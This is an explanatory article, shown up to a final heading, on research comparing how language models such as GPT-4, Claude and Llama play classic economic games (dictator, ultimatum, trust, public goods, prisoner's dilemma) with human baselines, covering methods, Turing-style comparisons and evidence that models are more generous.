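# Comparing frontier language models with people in classic games

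## The games, how people play them, and how a model is made to play

Since 2022, researchers have asked large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to play the simple games that economists use to study how people share, trust and cooperate. They then compare the models' choices with those of human subjects. These games are canonical, meaning that each has fixed rules and payoffs and that experimenters have run it with people many times, so a large record of human choices, the human baseline, already exists. The comparison matters to anyone who wants a model to bargain for them, and to social scientists who would like to use models in place of human subjects. Researchers disagree about what the results mean. Some conclude that models play like people, others that models are kinder, and others that they are better strategists. Sceptics think the answers reflect the wording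 of the question and the models' training text more than any stable way of playing.

In *A Turing Test*, Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023) told OpenAI's GPT-4 that it had $100 to divide with another player, who would simply receive whatever it gave. In 30 separate conversations, GPT-4 gave away $50 every time. The human baseline came from MobLab, a platform on which teachers run economics experiments in class. Its data cover 88,595 people across all the games, mostly college and high school students. Those who played this game gave away $25.68 on average, and many gave nothing. The older GPT-3.5 fell in between, giving about $35 on average, with answers from $20 to $80. OpenAI has since replaced both models several times, but researchers still usually design the experiment this way. How to interpret the $50 depends on how people normally play and on how the researchers put the question.

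### Five games and the usual human results

The request to divide $100 is the dictator game, the simplest of five games that recur in this literature. Economists have run all five so often that meta-analyses, which pool results from many experiments, now supply typical human figures. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) covered about 25 years of dictator experiments. *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Kuilen, 2004) gathered 75 results from 37 papers on the ultimatum game. *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) pooled 162 trust games with more than 23,000 participants. Their earlier working paper, *Cultures of Kindness*, had pooled 84 of them. The "selfish prediction" in the table is the choice of a player who cares only about their own money and expects everyone else to be the same.

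| Game | Rules | Selfish prediction | What people usually do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | One player divides a sum. The other has no say. | Keep everything. | Engel: 64% give something, and the average gift is 28%. |
| Ultimatum | A proposer offers a split. The responder accepts it, or refuses and leaves both with nothing. | Offer the smallest possible amount, and accept it. | Oosterbeek and colleagues: the average offer is 40%, and responders refuse 16% of offers. |
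| Trust | A sender passes on any part of an endowment. The experimenter triples it, and the receiver returns any part. | Send nothing, return nothing. | Johnson and Mislin: senders pass on 51%, and receivers return 37% of what they could return. |
| Public goods | Each member of a group keeps money or puts it in a pot. The experimenter increases the pot and shares it out equally. | Contribute nothing. | First contributions of 40–60%, then a decline. In the last round about 70% of people contribute nothing. |
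| Prisoner's dilemma, played once or a known number of times | Two players each cooperate or defect. Defection always pays the individual more, but both do better if both cooperate. | Defect, in every round. | Cooperation averages 47% over 37 studies, with single results from 5% to 97%. |

The MobLab students gave just under 26%, close to Engel's average for dictators, but that average covers widely varying procedures. Grech and colleagues (2022) found three designs in use. In the standard design, half of the subjects are dictators. In an interactive version, everybody gives and receives at the same time. In the third, everybody decides, but the experimenter pays out only half of the decisions. How much people give seems to depend on the design. It also depends on whether the dictator may take money from the other player as well as give it. Engel reported no significant effect of that option,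 but Zhang and Ortmann (2014) re-analysed his data and found that it clearly reduces giving.

In the ultimatum game, the responder can reject the proposer's offer and leave both with nothing, so proposers offer more than they would if the responder had no say. A responder who cared only about money would accept a single dollar, and a proposer who foresaw this would offer no more. Human responders, however, are likely to reject such a low offer. Some experimenters show the responder an actual offer, while others use the strategy method, asking in advance for the lowest offer the responder would accept. Oosterbeek and colleagues found in their meta-analysis that under the strategy method proposers offer more and responders demand more. Mei and colleagues used this method, and when they matched random human proposers with random human responders, a pair earned $68.70 on average out of a possible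 $100. Since a pair earns either $100 or nothing, about 31% of those offers must have been rejected, nearly twice the rate in the meta-analysis. A model could therefore reasonably be compared with either of two very different human refusal rates.

Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe introduced the trust game in 1995 with 32 pairs of players, each of whom started with $10. A selfish receiver keeps whatever arrives, so a selfish sender sends nothing. According to the summary in EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, only two of the 32 senders sent nothing, and the average transfer was $5.16. On average, senders got back 50 cents less than they had sent. Among the 28 receivers whose partner had sent more than a dollar, twelve returned a dollar or nothing, and another twelve returned more than the partner had sent. Because the money sent is tripled, a sender breaks even when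 the receiver returns a third of the tripled amount, so senders roughly broke even in the later experiments, where receivers returned 37%.

*The determinants of trust* draws on representative samples from Germany, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the United Kingdom and the United States. Senders passed on 60% of their endowment on average, but 40% of them passed on exactly half and 28% passed on everything. A model that sent 60% every time would match the average but choose differently from at least 68% of the senders.

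The public goods game extends the same tension to a group. In the version that Mei and colleagues used, each of four players has $20 and may put any part of it into a pot, and each then receives half of the pot's total. A dollar in the pot returns 50 cents to the player who contributed it and $2 to the group. Each player ends with $40 if all four contribute everything and $20 if nobody contributes. A player who keeps everything while the other three contribute everything ends with $50. Contributing nothing is therefore the selfish choice whatever the others do. People start by contributing about half their money and contribute less in later rounds, so a comparison with a model has to specify the round.

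Human results in the prisoner's dilemma vary so widely that the average is of little use by itself. MobLab's version pays each player $400 if both cooperate and $300 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $700 and the cooperator gets nothing. The game lasts five rounds, and 45.1% of the human players cooperated in the first. In *Risk and Temptation*, Mengel (2018) looked for the causes of the variation in 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants. The risk of cooperating alone best explained the variation in games that people play only once, while the temptation to defect against a cooperator best explained it in games with a known number of rounds. In *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) still considered knowledge of how payoffs affect cooperation incomplete, and ran three experiments with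 1,993 participants to improve it.

In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), models played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma that pays 8 points each for mutual cooperation, 5 each for mutual defection, 10 to a lone defector and 0 to a lone cooperator. Defecting on a cooperator raises a player's payoff by a quarter in this game, from 8 to 10, and by three quarters in the MobLab game, from $400 to $700. Mengel's result suggests that people would cooperate at different rates in the two games, so the MobLab figure would be a poor baseline for these models.

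### Equilibrium and levels of reasoning

The selfish predictions in the table are Nash equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In the dilemma with payoffs of 8, 5, 10 and 0, mutual defection is an equilibrium because each player gets 5 and would get 0 by switching alone to cooperation. Mutual cooperation is better for both players, at 8 each, but it is not an equilibrium because a player who switches alone to defection gets 10.

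The predictions for the ultimatum and trust games need a condition beyond Nash equilibrium. Suppose that a responder plans to refuse anything under $50 and that the proposer offers exactly $50. Neither gains by changing alone, so this rather fair outcome is also a Nash equilibrium. Game theorists reject it because the responder's threat is not credible. A selfish responder who was actually offered $10 would accept, since refusing would mean losing $10. An equilibrium is called subgame perfect if, at every point in the game, no player could gain by changing their plan alone from then on. The tiny offer in the ultimatum game and the zero transfer in the trust game are subgame perfect predictions.

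The same habit of reasoning from the end of the game, known as backward induction, settles the dilemma when the last round is known. In round 10 of a ten-round game, there is no later round in which the other player could reward or punish anything, so both players defect, as they would in a one-shot dilemma. In round 9, both know that round 10 will bring defection whatever they do now, so they have no reason to cooperate and defect there as well. The same argument applies to each earlier round, back to round 1. Two players who follow it earn 50 points each, whereas two who cooperated throughout would have earned 80 each. If the game has no end, or if the players do not know when it will end, they have no known last round to reason back from, and as Akata and colleagues point out, partly cooperative strategies can then be worthwhile.

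Backward induction also assumes that each player expects the other to reason in this way. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Against this opponent, defecting in every round earns 10 points once and 5 points nine times, for a total of 55, while cooperating for nine rounds and defecting only in the tenth earns 82. Equilibrium play is the best reply to an opponent who also plays the equilibrium, which people often don't do.

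Behavioural economists use level-k reasoning to describe people who think ahead a limited number of steps. A level-0 player acts without any strategy, and a level-k player best-responds to a player of level k−1. In a guessing game where the winner names the number closest to two-thirds of the average, level-0 players who pick at random between 0 and 100 average 50, level-1 players say 33, level-2 players say 22, and the Nash equilibrium is 0. Researchers can use these levels to describe and compare players, human or machine, who are neither naive nor at equilibrium.

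### Putting a game to a model

A language model takes in text and produces text, so researchers have to describe the game in words. For games with two options per player, Akata and colleagues turned the payoff table into four conditional sentences, one for each combination of choices, that gave the points both players would win. They also told the model that it would play ten rounds with the same partner. Mei and colleagues aimed to give their models the same instructions the human players had received, and two experts prepared the prompts.

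Calling the options "cooperate" and "defect" would give away which famous game this is and which choice sounds nicer, so Akata and colleagues used neutral letters such as J and F, in pairs that occur about equally often in English. To see whether the results held, they varied the letters, shuffled the order of the options and replaced points with dollars or coins. In one of these checks, GPT-4 played against a program that defected once and then always cooperated. They cooperated with each other at most 10% of the time in every variant except two, both of which used coins. Mei and colleagues kept the labels from MobLab, where a player cooperates by playing a "push" card and defects by playing a "pull" card.

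A session is one fresh run of a model, with no memory of earlier runs. Mei and colleagues ran 30 sessions for most roles in most games. They fixed the exact dated version of each model, because versions that share a name can answer the same question differently. They kept the default standing instruction that precedes the conversation, "You are a helpful assistant". They also left the temperature at 1, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each next token.

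In a repeated game, researchers have to supply the model's memory of earlier rounds. After each round, Akata and colleagues added a line recording both players' choices and scores, then sent the model the rules, the full history and the question again. When the model answers in round 7, its only information about round 6 is this written history, in which "you" chose J and won a certain number of points.

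Researchers have to convert a model's reply into a number or a choice. Mei and colleagues asked for one concrete decision, with the amount in square brackets. A pattern-matching program, or sometimes GPT-3.5, extracted the figure, and the researchers checked it by hand. Across the dictator, ultimatum and trust games, 1.33% of GPT-4's replies and 12.67% of GPT-3.5's contained no usable decision, and the researchers dropped those replies without replacing them. For their other games, they kept asking until they had enough valid answers, 30 for public goods and 90 for the prisoner's dilemma.

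Such losses were larger in a personality questionnaire from the same study, where nearly 30% of GPT-3.5's replies to the conscientiousness items were invalid. Dropping invalid replies does no harm if they occur at random. But if a model tends to refuse instead of giving one kind of answer, such as a greedy one, both dropping the refusals and asking again will make the model look more uniform than it is, and perhaps more generous.

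Much of this procedure is the same in experiments with people, where researchers also write instructions, pick neutral labels and discard unusable responses. But they can't return a student to the moment before their first decision and ask again 30 times, which is how they normally collect data from a model, using a fresh session each time. The model's answers therefore all come from one player, while the human answers come from thousands, and Mei and colleagues warn that variation among one model's answers is different from variation among people.

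Pasting in the history also differs from laboratory practice, where people have to remember earlier rounds and may misremember them, while a model gets a complete record every time. A researcher could even paste in rounds that never took place, which would be hard to do with a person who was there. Researchers can also ask a model again until it gives a valid answer and remove all trace of the failed attempts, which they can't do with a person. Finally, the model plays for imaginary dollars, whereas laboratory subjects usually play for real money.

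### Resemblance, score and prediction

A researcher who has both the model's choices and people's can ask whether the model chooses as people do, whether it scores higher than they do, and whether it predicts their choices. These are separate questions, and much of the disagreement in this field comes from treating an answer to one as an answer to another.

Whether a model resembles people depends on the measure. Mei and colleagues drew one choice at random from the model and one from the human data, and checked which was more common among people. By this test, GPT-4 did at least as well as a random human in the dictator game, although the $50 it gave away is nearly double the human average of $26. This can happen because an even split is a common choice, while the average combines people who share equally with people who keep everything. Comparing only the averages would have led to the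 opposite conclusion.

A model's score is based on its payoffs, which depend on the opponent. The same study matched each model's choices with those of random human partners. In the first round of the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 cooperated in 91.7% of sessions, about twice as often as people, and earned $205 on average, compared with $345 for a human player. As proposer in the ultimatum game, it offered an even split every time and earned $46, compared with $34 for human proposers. The inclination to share that lowered its earnings in the prisoner's dilemma raised them here. Akata and colleagues instead divided a model's points by the most it could have won if both players had always chosen in its favour. GPT-4 reached 0.854 on this measure across six families of games, the highest of the five models they tested, but the measure doesn't show whether people would have done better or worse.

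Researchers test prediction by giving the model the rules of a game and asking what someone else will choose. A model can predict people well and still play quite differently from them. Akata and colleagues found this in a coordination game where two players win points only if they pick the same option, but each prefers a different one. People often solve it by taking turns. GPT-4 kept choosing its own preferred option against a partner that took turns, even though further checks showed that it could predict the partner's moves. It coordinated better when the researchers asked it to predict the partner's move before choosing its own.

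Which of these results matters depends on the purpose of the comparison. A psychologist who wants a stand-in for human subjects needs a model that resembles people, or at least predicts them well, and can accept a low score. A company that wants an agent to negotiate with its suppliers cares about the score and about predicting the other side, and has no particular reason to want an agent that plays like a student.

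## The case that models play like people

The first evidence that models play like people came from models older than ChatGPT. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, tried to reproduce whole experiments with many different participants, rather than imitate one person convincingly. For the ultimatum game, they wrote a short scenario in which, for example, Mr. Wagner keeps $6 of his $10 and offers Ms. Huang the other $4. The scenario ended with "Ms. Huang decides to", and the researchers recorded the probabilities the model assigned to "accept" and "reject". They did this for every whole-dollar offer from $0 to $10 and for 10,000 pairs of names, which combined "Mr." or "Ms." with surnames from a racially varied American list.

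The study tested five OpenAI models on the ultimatum game. With text-davinci-002, the most capable of the five, simulated responders almost always accepted offers of at least half the money and rarely accepted $0 or $1, and their acceptance rates closely followed those from human studies. The smaller models accepted at much the same rate whatever the offer. The most capable model therefore reproduced a well-known human departure from equilibrium play, and the trend suggested that larger models would match human play even more closely.

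The names also had a consistent effect. A pair of names that raised the chance of accepting $2 also raised the chance of accepting $3, with correlations above 0.9 among offers from $1 to $4. The largest differences were by gender. Simulated men accepted $2 from a woman about 60% of the time, while simulated women accepted $2 from a man about 20% of the time. Human studies have repeatedly found gender differences in this game, but not always the same ones, so the gap is better evidence that the model could simulate a varied group than that it simulated the variation accurately.

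Aher and colleagues took care not to choose a prompt because it gave human-looking results. They adjusted the wording only until the model nearly always continued with one of the two valid words, and looked at the acceptance rates afterwards. They wrote new materials for the study's other three experiments, in case the model had read the originals, but ran the ultimatum game in its familiar form. The model may therefore have learned the human pattern from published accounts of the game. It was also completing a story about someone else, which is closer to predicting a player's choice than to playing the game.

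### The argument for stand-ins

Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, called this use of models *Homo silicus*, after the *Homo economicus* of economic theory. An economist gives *Homo economicus* money, information and preferences and works out what he would do. With *Homo silicus*, the economist writes these into a prompt and runs the model. The paper's first draft tested GPT-3 on versions of four known studies: dictator games, a survey about the price of snow shovels after a storm, a choice between safety budgets, and a hiring experiment. In the hiring experiment, GPT-3 played an employer choosing between two applicants. A $15 minimum wage raised the hired worker's pay by $1.83 an hour and experience by about two months. A field experiment with real employers also found a shift towards more experienced workers.

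Horton and colleagues argue that models should be able to simulate people because they learn from most of published social science and from text in which people haggle, shop and weigh up job offers, and because developers then train them to respond to prompts much as a person would. A simulated experiment takes minutes and costs next to nothing, so a researcher can use it to find out whether a result depends on the wording of a question, or how many human subjects a study will need. Horton and colleagues still want the results confirmed with human subjects, and compare the simulation to a toy model in economic theory, useful as a source of ideas rather than data. Aher and colleagues also suggest simulating experiments that would be too dangerous to run on people, such as testing what to say to someone who is suicidal.

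Both groups also reported results that weaken the argument. Aher and colleagues asked simulated participants general-knowledge questions, to which real people give scattered and often wrong answers. The participants simulated by ChatGPT and GPT-4 typically gave exactly the right answer, even for the melting point of aluminium. The smaller, older models did not have this problem, which Aher and colleagues suspected came from training for truthfulness. This reversed the pattern in the ultimatum game, where the more capable models had behaved more like people.

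The 2026 revision of Horton's paper repeats the dictator games with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and a DeepSeek model. The dictator chooses between two fixed allocations. In one game, 52% of the human subjects preferred 400 for each player to a less equal allocation with a larger total. Across the games, models without a persona prompt chose quite differently from the human subjects, although the original paper was almost certainly in their training text. Llama leaned towards selfishness and the other three towards the largest total. The models mostly complied when a persona prompt told them to care only about fairness or only about their own payoff. Horton and colleagues then mixed such personas in proportions fitted to the human data, which roughly halved the error in a new set of games. The revised case for using models as stand-ins for people therefore depends on persona prompts.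 Horton advises Anthropic, and he and his two co-authors have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, which hosts the software for these simulations.

### A Turing test without a judge

Mei and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 no character beyond the default "helpful assistant". The models played the five canonical games and the bomb risk game, in which a player opens any number of 100 boxes and earns money for each, but loses everything if an opened box holds a bomb. Opening 50 boxes gives the highest expected earnings. The ultimatum and trust games have two roles each, so there were eight roles in all. The MobLab players again supplied the human baseline.

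Mei and colleagues compared a random action by the model with a random human action. The action more common among people won, and equally common actions tied. They repeated the draw 10,000 times for each role and also drew pairs of humans as a benchmark.

Suppose that people choose A, B and C 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and that a machine always plays A. The machine ties half the time, when the human also plays A, and wins the other half, when the human plays B or C, which are less common than A, so it never loses. A random human playing another random human ties 38% of the time (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) and wins and loses 31% each. A machine that copied the human distribution exactly would do no better than that random human, so by this rule it would rank below the machine that always plays A.

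The table gives GPT-4's results under this rule.

| Game and role | What GPT-4 did | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | Gave $50 every time | 45.6% | 20.6% | 33.9% |
| Ultimatum, proposer | Offered $50 every time | 66.1% | 33.9% | 0% |
| Ultimatum, responder | Most often demanded $1, or else $50 | 38.8% | 18.6% | 42.6% |
| Trust, sender | Most often sent $50, never more | 24.8% | 10.0% | 65.2% |
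| Trust, receiver of $150 | Most often returned $100 or $75 | 53.0% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| Public goods | Most often contributed $10 of $20 | 63.4% | 20.6% | 15.9% |
| Bomb risk | Most often opened 50 boxes | 66.0% | 18.5% | 15.5% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, round 1 | Cooperated in 91.7% of sessions | 3.8% | 45.9% | 50.3% |
| Average | | 45.2% | 23.5% | 31.3% |

A random human averaged 39.5% wins and 39.5% losses, so GPT-4 passed. GPT-3.5, with 30.0% wins and 45.3% losses, failed.

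As ultimatum proposer, GPT-4 played exactly like the constant player in the example. It always offered $50, which was also the most common offer among people, made by about a third of them. GPT-4 also always gave $50 in the dictator game, but there it lost a third of the draws. Only about a fifth of people gave $50 in that game, and the figures imply that a single other choice, presumably giving nothing, was more common. GPT-3.5, like people, offered more as a proposer (about $45) than it gave as a dictator. GPT-4 gave the same amount in both roles, yet it scored higher than GPT-3.5 in each.

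GPT-4's play as a responder looks strange for a single player. It most often said it would accept as little as $1, as a purely selfish responder would. Fewer than a fifth of people chose this. Its other frequent answer was to demand an even split, which is close to the most common human answer. GPT-3.5's demands clustered around $30. GPT-4 scored slightly worse in this role than a randomly chosen person.

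GPT-4 did badly in two roles. In the prisoner's dilemma, 54.9% of people defected in the first round, so the rule counts defection as the human choice and GPT-4 could win only in the few sessions where it defected. A program that always defected would have won 45.1% of the comparisons and tied the rest, passing more convincingly than the human players themselves. In the trust game, GPT-4 usually sent half its money, while the MobLab players tended towards the extremes and a large group sent everything. This second failure may be due as much to the baseline as to the model. In the six-country samples in *The determinants of trust*, 40% of senders sent exactly half. Against those people, a model that always sent half would win 60% of the comparisons and tie the rest.

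### What "indistinguishable" means here

In a footnote, Mei and colleagues consider a different rule, under which the interrogator also knows how the machine usually plays. In the example, an interrogator who saw one player choose A and the other choose B would know that the machine chose A. A machine that always made the most common human choice would therefore lose half the draws and tie the other half, when the human also chose A. Mei and colleagues write that it would always lose, which is not strictly correct. A machine that copied the human distribution would tie every draw, so this rule reverses the ranking from the first rule.

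Mei and colleagues preferred their own rule because Turing's interrogator has no prior knowledge of how the machine behaves. That is a fair reading of Turing, and it fits someone who deals with a chatbot once. But a researcher who runs the same model hundreds of times as a stand-in for people soon learns its habits, so the second rule fits that use better.

Mei, Xie and colleagues (2024) describe GPT-4's traits as "statistically indistinguishable from a random human" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* version of *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans*. For the games, this means that if one decision by GPT-4 is compared with one by a random person, judging only by how common each decision is among people, GPT-4's will look at least as typical on average over the eight roles. Because the phrase covers single decisions and an average over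 roles, GPT-4 may still do badly in some roles, and 30 of its decisions may not pass for those of 30 people. If a fifth of people give exactly $50 as dictators, the chance that 30 random people would all do so is far below one in a billion. Mei and colleagues do not count this against the model, since they compare it to one person asked repeatedly rather than to a crowd.

The media release in Scimex's *Is ChatGPT a better person than you?* broadened the claim, saying that GPT-4 passed a Turing test and giving the number of humans as 108,314. That total includes 19,719 people from a separate personality survey, who did not play the games. No human judge took part in the test. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, used judges, who tried to pick out the human after short conversations with a person and a machine. Three AI systems with suitable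 prompts passed as the human at least half the time. Neither passing nor failing that test shows whether a model shares money as people do.

### Reactions to partners, wording and experience

People also change their play when a partner lets them down, when someone is watching, or when they have just played the other role. A model that made typical first moves but never reacted to its circumstances would not play much like a person, so Mei and colleagues tested several such situations.

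In the prisoner's dilemma, the other player was set to defect in the first two rounds. Every GPT-4 session that had cooperated in the first round switched to defection in the second, as tit-for-tat would. Most people who had cooperated did the same, and so did most GPT-3.5 sessions. But in the third round, GPT-4 cooperated in 25 of 30 sessions, where tit-for-tat would have defected.

Small changes in wording substantially affected how much GPT-3.5 gave as dictator. Its average gift rose from $35 to $46 when the prompt asked it to explain its choice, and to $42 when the prompt mentioned a game host who handed over the money. GPT-4 still gave $50 in both cases, but its demands as ultimatum responder varied more with the prompt. It mostly accepted $1 when told it was a mathematician and mostly demanded $50 when told it was a legislator. It also demanded more on average when the prompt gave the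 proposer's gender, whichever it was.

Earlier play in the same conversation also changed the models' choices. In the trust game, both models sent more as senders after playing the receiver, and returned more as receivers after playing the sender. In the ultimatum game, GPT-4 demanded less as the responder after playing the proposer, with its median demand falling to $15. In the bomb risk game, GPT-3.5 became more cautious after a bomb had gone off. It usually opened 50 boxes in the first round, 25 after one explosion and 10 after two, although the rounds were independent. People also became more cautious after an explosion, but less so than GPT-3.5. GPT-4 mostly kept opening 50 boxes.

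Mei and colleagues describe these reactions as signs of human-like complexity, though they call the analysis "far from systematic". The reactions show that the models respond to context, as people do. Showing that they respond in the same way would require human subjects under the same changes, and for most of these changes the study had none. Where it does have human data, the match is uneven. In the trust game, people and GPT-3.5 tended to return a larger share of what they received as the amount sent grew. GPT-4 tended to return a smaller share, usually two-thirds when the sender put in $50 and half when the sender put in the full $100. Sceptics can also read the mathematician and the legislator as evidence that GPT-4 has no settled way of playing this role.

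### The weight on one's own payoff

Mei and colleagues also looked for a single preference that would account for the choices in all the games. They supposed that a player tries to maximise

b × own payoff + (1 − b) × partner's payoff,

where b is the weight on the player's own money. A player with b = 1 is purely selfish, one with b = 0 cares only about the partner, and one with b = 0.5 cares about the total and not about who gets it. For each value of b, they worked out the best result available against a random human partner, and then how far each actual choice fell short of it as a proportion. They squared the shortfalls and averaged them. In the dictator game, a player with b = 1 would keep all $100, so a gift of $50 falls short by half and its squared error is 0.25.

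The weight b that best fit all the games was 0.5 for both models and 0.6 for people. Mei and colleagues conclude that the chatbots act as if they valued their partner's money as much as their own, while people slightly favor themselves. The published average errors, rounded to two decimals, seem to give only weak support for this difference. The error for people is 0.05 at a weight of 0.5 and 0.04 at 0.6. GPT-4's error is 0.03 at both weights, and GPT-3.5's is 0.05 at both. GPT-4's choices fit the formula better than people's, as one would expect when comparing a single model with a large group of people whose preferences differ.

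When b is exactly 0.5, the formula also rates every division of $100 equally, because the total is always the same. A dictator who keeps everything therefore fits b = 0.5 as perfectly as one who shares equally. Mei and colleagues tried a second version that uses the square roots of the payoffs, under which a player with b = 0.5 prefers an even split to any other. This version separates GPT-4 from people in the dictator game, with GPT-4's gifts fitting best at 0.5 and people's at about 0.7.

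In the ultimatum game, by contrast, a purely selfish weight of 1 best fitted people and both models. GPT-4's even split is close to the most profitable offer against the MobLab responders, who often refused lower offers, so both a fair player and a selfish one would have made it. The overall figure of 0.5 therefore summarises GPT-4's choices across games and cannot establish the motive behind any one of them.

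### The same test on later models

Much of the original team repeated the test on models available in July 2024. In *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2024) collected 50 valid answers per role from each model and compared them with the same MobLab data. A weight of 0.5 again gave the best fit, this time for all five of the companies' leading models. Xie and colleagues also measured the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much of one distribution would have to move, and how far, to match the other. It is zero when the two are identical, so a model that always gives the same answer cannot do well on it against a varied population.

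| Player | Wins | Losses | Distance from the human distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random human | 39.5% | 39.5% | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 46.4% | 24.1% | 22.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 41.6% | 36.0% | 20.5 |
| GPT-4o | 40.6% | 37.2% | 24.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.3% | 43.5% | 20.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 29.9% | 52.9% | 22.2 |

Not every capable model passes the test. Xie and colleagues write that all the chatbots showed a remarkable ability to pass it, which is generous to Claude and Gemini. Claude lost more often than it won, and Gemini lost more than half its draws, partly because it often offered $90 or more as the proposer in the ultimatum game.

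The two measures also rank the models differently. Llama had the best record in the draws, but its choices as a whole were further from the human distribution than Claude's. All five models were more than 20 away from people, while Llama and Mistral were only 4.5 apart. A June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 was the closest to people of the 17 model versions in the study, probably because its answers varied more. An earlier version of GPT-3.5 was the model that had failed the original Turing test.

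Updates also did not bring the models closer to a human population. The newest GPT-4 version in the study gave more concentrated answers than older versions in every game except bomb risk, and GPT-3.5's answers became less varied in several roles. The smaller Llama 3 and Claude 3 models gave more varied answers than the larger ones. These findings run against the hope that better models would make better stand-ins for people, which Aher and colleagues' ultimatum game results had raised.

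Mei's team suggested in a University of Michigan interview by Jared Wadley that ChatGPT's tendency to cooperate could make people more willing to trust it with negotiation or caregiving. They also warned that its preferences were much narrower than people's, which limits its use in product design, policymaking and education, where the differences between people matter.

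## The case that models are kinder than people

GPT-4 gave away twice as much as the MobLab students in the dictator game and cooperated about twice as often in the prisoner's dilemma. Some researchers conclude from results like these that models consistently give and cooperate more than people do. The usual explanation is that developers train chatbots to be helpful and agreeable, and that this behavior carries over into games.

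Cooperation is not always a sign of kindness, however. In a repeated game, even a selfish player may cooperate to keep the partner cooperating. In a one-shot dilemma, cooperating costs the player money and benefits only the partner. The best evidence of kindness therefore comes from dictator games, one-shot dilemmas and the last round of repeated games.

### The early results

In *Playing games with GPT*, Brookins and DeBacker (2024) had GPT-3.5 play a dictator game and a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The model cooperated about 65% of the time, compared with 37% for people in laboratory experiments, and it divided money more evenly than human dictators did. Human cooperation varies a great deal with the payoffs, but the model also cooperated well above the 45% rate of the MobLab players.

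*Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) used much longer games. GPT-3.5 and two Meta models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, played dilemmas of 100 rounds, with each game repeated 100 times. Their opponent was a program that cooperated at random with a fixed probability, which the researchers varied between games. It never reacted to the other player's moves, so defecting earned more in every round and did not reduce later earnings. The prompt also told the models to collect as many points as possible in the long run. A model that cooperated therefore either was giving points away or had not worked out how its opponent played. The researchers could at least rule out simpler confusions by asking about the rules, past moves and running totals. The models answered most of these questions correctly 80% to 100% of the time.

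In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people usually do, and were especially forgiving when the opponent defected less than 30% of the time. Llama 3 mostly defected unless the opponent always cooperated, which Fontana and colleagues consider closer to human play. The comparison with people is only approximate, because the human figures come from published experiments in which people did not face the same randomly playing opponents. The models did face the same opponents, so they can be compared more directly, and Llama 3 was much less cooperative than Llama 2.

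The 2024 follow-up to the MobLab study extended the finding to models from five companies. Xie and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large 2 cooperated in all of their prisoner's dilemma sessions, GPT-4o in 94% and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 60%. All five were above the human rate of 45%. Most of the models also gave away $50 in the dictator game.

In other games the same models were not especially generous. Most contributed $10 of their $20 to the public good, about what people contribute at the start. As senders in the trust game, Claude and Gemini passed on $53 and $51 on average and the others mostly $50, while many people sent everything. The small Llama 3 8B played more cautiously than the 70B version in several games. By the end of 2024, the evidence that models were kinder than people was strong in the dictator game and the prisoner's dilemma, and weak elsewhere.

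### Ten models and a thousandfold range of stakes

In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) tested ten models in a setting that encourages kindness less. They copied an experiment that Andersen and colleagues had run with 916 people in villages in north-east India. The villagers played an ultimatum game for sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees, or about 1.6 to 1,600 hours of local wages. The instructions pointed out that a responder who wants money should accept any offer, so a proposer should offer as little as possible. Villagers who read this offered 19% of the sum on average, less than half the usual 40%.

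The models received nearly the same text, opening with a request to answer as if they were human. Polachek and colleagues added a stake of 200,000 rupees and a dictator version of the game, and told the models they had either no prior wealth or 493 rupees. They asked each model 150 times per condition, or 3,000 times across the two games.

| Player | Average ultimatum offer | Larger share given as dictator or as proposer? |
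|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | Proposer |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | Proposer |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | Dictator |
| GPT-4o | 34% | Dictator |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28% | Proposer, except at the highest stake |
| GPT-4 | 23% | Dictator |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 20% | Proposer |
| Villagers | 19% | Ultimatum game only |
| Kimi K1.5 | 6% | Dictator |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | Proposer |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | Dictator |

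Four models offered more than the villagers at every stake, two offered less at every stake, and the other four offered more at some stakes and less at others. Only GPT-5.1 offered more than the 40% that people offer under ordinary instructions, although the villagers are the fairer comparison because they read the same argument for low offers as the models did. DeepSeek-R1 almost always gave nothing as a dictator. As a proposer, its most common offer was one rupee, and its written reasoning covered how little it could offer without being refused.

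Some of the models' generosity also isn't what one would expect from a concern for others. Nine of the ten models offered a smaller share when they already had 493 rupees, whereas wealth made no significant difference to the villagers' offers. A player who cared about equality would, if anything, share more when richer. Five models gave more as dictators than as proposers. Polachek and colleagues interpret this as a failure to see that a responder can refuse.

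The oddest results come from Gemini 1.5 Pro, which often offered $90 or more out of $100 in Xie's study but offered 2% here. The instructions differ, and the argument for a minimal offer may have lowered its offer here. But $90 to $99 is also the amount a selfish proposer would keep. If the model sometimes stated its own share when asked for its partner's, Xie and colleagues would have recorded extremely selfish offers as altruistic. They treat the offers as altruistic and do not discuss this possibility.

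### Twenty-five models over ten rounds

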